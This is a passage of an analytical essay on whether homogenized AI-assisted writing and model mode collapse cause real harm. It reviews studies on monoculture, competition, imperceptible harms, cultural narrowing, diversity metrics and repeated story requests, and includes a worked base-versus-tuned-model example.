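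No reader could notice this kind of loss, because it consists of results that nobody collected. But it can be avoided. Hedden and Raghavan point out that large platforms already test less promising options, and that a few users who ignore the recommendations can explore enough for everybody. In their simulations of hiring, a single algorithm that pooled the information of many separate ones performed about as well as they did, or better.

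They also suggest that randomization or personalization could restore some of the variety. Many people could then write with the same model without ending up with the same ideas, as long as it gave them different answers, but mode collapse makes different answers less likely.

The models of hiring also give little reason to expect a catastrophe, though they are not about creative work. Hedden and Raghavan cite a result that firms free to choose their own methods end up with at least half of the best possible total value, and usually much more. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in markets that fit its model.

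### Does competition solve the problem?

Writers who compete for customers have a reason to avoid producing the same thing as everybody else. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) illustrates this with Scattergories, a game in which players name something that fits a category and begins with a given letter. A valid answer scores only if no other player gives it, so for a fish beginning with S, "snapper" may be a better choice than "salmon" because fewer people think of it.

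Raghavan proves that in a mathematical version of such a market, stronger competition leads to more varied output. He also had language models play the game and found that the best model depended on how strong the competition was. A model that gives good answers on its own may do badly against rivals that give the same ones. The market still ends up with less variety than would be best for everyone, because a player who chooses a common answer lowers its value for others and doesn't bear that loss.

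Competition is least likely to restore variety where readers don't notice that it's missing. It encourages variety in Scattergories because the players compare their answers. A reader who sees only one story can't penalize its author for copying the plot of another. Sellers of similar products may still lose money because they split the same buyers, but someone who asks an assistant for a private bedtime story isn't selling anything.

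### Effects too small to perceive

One writer who starts to use an assistant hardly changes the variety of everything people write. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argues that even effects this small can count. He imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by one thousandth of the full amount. No victim can feel the difference that one torturer makes, but by the end of the day all the victims are in agony.

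If an effect that nobody can perceive is never a harm, then none of Parfit's torturers has harmed anyone. Parfit finds this absurd and concludes that an act can be wrong because of its effects even if nobody can perceive them. McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, frames the question as whether there can be imperceptible harms and benefits at all.

A skeptic can answer that pain is something people feel, so a step that feels no different makes the pain no worse. But then it's hard to explain how a thousand such steps add up to agony. Either some steps do make the pain worse, though the victims can't tell which, or the torturers are to blame for what they do as a group.

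Parfit later changed his mind about the second of these explanations. One of the five mistakes he identified is to think, as Petersson puts it in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, that "the only relevant effects are the effects of this particular act". In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, Parfit withdraws this criticism and says that we never need to appeal to the effects of what a group does together. This doesn't settle whether a single imperceptible effect can be a harm, because someone can reject the appeal to group effects and still hold that each press of the button makes the pain slightly worse.

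Parfit's argument is a good reason not to dismiss a writer's contribution to sameness just because it's tiny. But his victims end up in agony, and nobody doubts that the combined effect is bad. With AI-assisted stories, the combined effect may go unnoticed, because each person reads only a few. Parfit's argument can't show that this effect is a harm. That would take separate evidence of a loss, such as a solution that none of the ten teams found.

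### Language that tells readers less

The loss may also be cultural. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) review research on language, perspectives and reasoning, and argue that language models narrow all three. In their account, a model favors common patterns because it learns to predict likely words. People absorb these patterns as they write with it, and developers then train new models on the resulting text. The patterns also tend to come from English-speaking and wealthy populations, so the convergence is toward how those populations write and think.

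Some evidence concerns what readers can learn from a text. Sourati and colleagues report from their own earlier work that using a model to rewrite or generate text weakens the stylistic cues that reveal an author's characteristics. They also cite findings that styles have become less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing. In the experiment by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, Indian participants wrote about subjects such as food. With AI suggestions, their essays became more like those of American participants and included fewer references to local rituals and symbols.

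Weaker cues can mislead readers who don't know they have changed. If AI help makes every letter to a newspaper sound confident, as the ratings that Röttger and colleagues collected suggest it might, an editor can no longer use tone to tell which writers really are confident. Noticing the sameness would help here, because an editor who knew that the confidence came from the AI could discount it.

Some writers will be glad to lose these cues. A job applicant may not want an employer to guess her age or social class from her prose, and a fluent letter can spare someone writing in a second language from unfair treatment. Whether losing the cues is a harm therefore depends on who wanted the information and what they would have done with it. This defense of sameness is weaker for the essays about food, since a writer describing a local custom presumably wants it to stay in the text.

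It's also hard to say how much of the loss of linguistic variety is due to language models. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that global communication was reducing variety before these models existed. They also note that no long-term studies have examined how people's reasoning changes when they rely on the models, and that nobody knows whether any changes would be permanent. Their concern that a standard step-by-step way of reasoning will displace others is plausible, but most of the evidence they cite for it is about models rather than people.

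### Is the measured drop large enough to matter?

Skeptics can accept all of these arguments in principle and still deny that the measured drop in diversity is big enough to cause the harm they describe. Some of the drop comes from text length, shared topics or the removal of bad answers, as when Shypula and colleagues counted only programs that worked. Some of it is real but tiny, like the difference in similarity between Doshi and Hauser's assisted and unaided stories.

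A proposal from May 2026 tries to deal with part of this objection by measuring models against people. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, want developers to estimate the risk before release, without having to run an experiment on human-AI writing for each new model. They collect outputs from a model and from unaided people who had the same task, then calculate the average similarity within each group on a scale from 0 to 1:

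excess crowding = model similarity − human similarity (or 0 if this is negative)

diversity ratio = (1 − model similarity) ÷ (1 − human similarity)

A ratio of 1 or more means the model's outputs are at least as varied as people's. In one task, 95 people wrote slogans for a new smartphone. The published results imply an average similarity of about 0.60 for the human slogans and 0.93 for those by GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. The excess is therefore 0.33, and the ratio is 0.18.

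Azad and Baten tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on slogans, very short stories and unusual uses for everyday objects. All nine ratios were below 1 and stayed there with other measures of similarity, though some rose a great deal. When two answers counted as alike only if they proposed the same use for an object, the ratios were 0.72 to 0.94. For stories, comparing plot summaries instead of the full text raised GPT-5.4's ratio from 0.37 to 0.51. The whole gap is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of one metric, but its size depends on what counts as similar.

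The ratio describes the texts, and Azad and Baten use a further formula to estimate what the crowding costs a writer:

cost = value of being distinctive × (1 − e^(−other users × excess crowding))

By one formula, a writer among ten other users would lose 73 to 96 percent of the value of being distinctive. These figures are hard to accept because the formula treats average similarity as if it were the chance that two texts are duplicates. With the human slogans' similarity of 0.60, the same formula implies that an unaided person's slogan would lose more than 99 percent of its distinctiveness among ten human rivals. Yet 650 of the 659 human slogans were different from one another. The formula makes more sense for the unusual uses, where similarity is the chance that two people give the same answer.

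The test also gives every simulated user the same prompt, while real users often supply a lot of detail. Azad and Baten found that variety depends strongly on the prompt. When they assigned the models a range of personalities, the ratio rose in eight of the nine cases, and GPT-5.4's ratio for slogans went up by 0.75. They also acknowledge that the test leaves out how people choose among suggestions and edit them. The test is most useful for comparing models or prompts before developers decide which ones to test with people. They don't report whether readers could see the differences.

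### Tasks that call for one answer

A question about the largest Spanish-speaking country should get the same answer every time. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* that researchers have to decide what kind of variety a task needs before they call a lack of variety a problem. They distinguish eight types of task. For a math problem, the answer should stay the same but the method can vary. For a story, the plot, genre or point of view should change, not just the vocabulary.

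In one test, 22 annotators marked 105 pairs of answers as "same" or "different". Half judged whether a user would find the answers meaningfully different, and the other half received a definition for each type of task. The two groups' majority verdicts had a correlation of 0.90, so people seem to adjust their standards to the task without being given definitions.

Embeddings don't make the same adjustment. Their correlation with the first group's verdicts was 0.79 for creative writing but only 0.43 for questions with one correct answer, where two responses can state the same fact in different words. Each type of task had only 15 pairs, so these figures are rough.

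Attempts to increase variety can also do harm. When Jain and colleagues raised the temperature or gave models general instructions to be diverse, the models gave an average of about two different answers to questions with only one correct answer, so some of the answers must have been wrong.

This is a strong objection to using a single diversity score for all of a model's uses, but it doesn't apply much to fiction or research ideas, the main subjects of the studies in which readers judged sameness. Jain and colleagues themselves treat repetition in creative writing as undesirable. Even for factual questions, agreement is only good when the shared answer is right. If an assistant gives millions of people the same wrong answer, they can't correct it by asking each other.

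The team's preliminary experiments also suggest that alignment can shrink the range of likely next words without collapsing meaningful variety. This is a reason to check what kind of variety a model has lost before assuming that the loss affects readers.

### Readers who ask for the same story again

Readers also enjoy repetition in much human fiction. Romance readers expect a happy ending, and a detective story that never named the murderer would disappoint most readers. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) cites a study of audiobook users in which one person listened to Stieg Larsson's *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo* trilogy repeatedly, averaging more than five hours a day.

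Gupta and colleagues found similar behavior among people who use AI to write fiction. They analyzed 573,453 English conversations with ChatGPT models from April 2023 to May 2024. Users had agreed to make them public in exchange for free access. About a third of the conversations involved fiction. One user began nearly the same story thousands of times over several months, usually about a video game character who unexpectedly goes into labor. Gupta and colleagues call such users "infinite story demanders".

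To measure repetition, they grouped each user's opening prompts by similarity:

repetition rate = 1 − (number of groups ÷ number of conversations)

Someone with ten conversations about three story ideas has a rate of 70 percent. The average was 42 percent among users with at least two conversations about fiction, 69 percent among the most active 2 percent, and 85 percent among the top ten. The rate tends to rise with the number of conversations because people rarely have a new idea every time, so heavy users would score higher even if they were no more inclined to repeat themselves than other users.

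But these figures describe requests, so we can infer little from them about how similar the resulting stories were. Gupta and colleagues suggest that many users enjoy seeing the same story turn out differently each time. If so, a model that always wrote the same ending would spoil their enjoyment, and they would be among the first to notice. Others may have kept asking because they didn't like what they got. Gupta and colleagues can't tell these motives apart, since they don't know who the users were or what they did with the stories.

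The users are also unusual, so we can't infer what most readers want from a few people's love of one story. Two percent of those who requested fiction produced more than 80 percent of the fiction conversations. When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, the share involving fiction fell from 34 to 7.1 percent.

Even if every reader enjoyed repetition, that would answer only the complaint that AI fiction is boring. A reader can love a formula and still benefit from a culture where other people try new ones. Human genre fiction is repetitive too, but a reader who gets tired of romance can pick up a horror novel by someone with different habits. Switching genres offers less variety if the same AI assistant wrote both books and gave each a narrator who explains the theme at the end.

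### Which harms depend on noticing

Some harms from sameness occur only if readers notice it, while others may be worse if they don't. Each harm needs its own kind of evidence.

| Possible harm | Must a reader notice the sameness? | What would show it | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | Yes, at least as a sense that a text is familiar | The same people rate stories over several weeks, some from a varied model and some from a repetitive one | Ratings of sets, and comments from people who read many AI texts; no long-term experiment |
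| Lost exploration | No | Groups with shared or separate sources of ideas work on problems with checkable solutions | Mathematical models, and counts of duplicated research ideas; no measured loss of discoveries |
| Distorted impressions of writers | No, and noticing may help readers correct for it | Readers judge writers whose actual confidence or background is known | Large experiments by Röttger and colleagues on how AI help changes readers' impressions |
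| Cultural narrowing | No, though people who know the older style may see it | Researchers follow communities for years and compare heavy users of AI with people who seldom use it | Short experiments, and signs of less varied style online, which Sourati and colleagues review |

The best direct evidence of harm is that AI writing gives readers distorted impressions of writers, but that harm is only partly about sameness. A reader who mistakes a hesitant writer for a confident one has been misled even if nobody else uses AI. The harm that depends most directly on sameness is that groups explore fewer ideas. It also has the clearest theory behind it, but nobody has yet shown that a real group solved fewer problems because its members used the same model.

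To test this, researchers could give some groups of ten teams an assistant that suggests similar ideas and other groups one that suggests varied ideas of equal average quality. Every group would work on design problems with measurable results, such as building the strongest bridge from a fixed amount of material. If each group's best design tended to be better when the ideas were varied, the sameness would have done harm whether or not anyone noticed it.

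### What this means for judging mode collapse

Neither a drop in a diversity metric nor readers' indifference is enough to show whether a model's mode collapse does harm. Suppose a base model's ten answers to a design problem contain eight different ideas, each with a 2 percent chance of working, and the tuned model's ten answers contain only three. The table compares two possible outcomes, assuming the ideas succeed or fail independently.

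| Model | Different ideas | Chance that each works | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8 | 2% | 15% |
| Tuned model, first outcome | 3 | 20% | 49% |
| Tuned model, second outcome | 3 | 3% | 9% |

The number of different ideas falls by the same amount in both outcomes. Readers who rate one idea at a time, if they can judge quality at all, will prefer the tuned model in both, since 20 percent and 3 percent are each better than 2 percent. But someone who wants at least one working design is much better off with the tuned model in the first outcome and worse off with it in the second. To tell the two outcomes apart, a developer needs to know how good the remaining ideas are and how many of the discarded ones were worth having.

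Whether sameness is a real harm also depends on how people use the answers. Someone who asks once and uses the answer should choose the tuned model even in the second outcome, because its typical idea is a little better, but someone who asks for ten ideas and tests them all should choose the base model. A company with a million users who each ask once has to weigh the slightly better idea each user gets against the smaller variety of ideas they try as a group.
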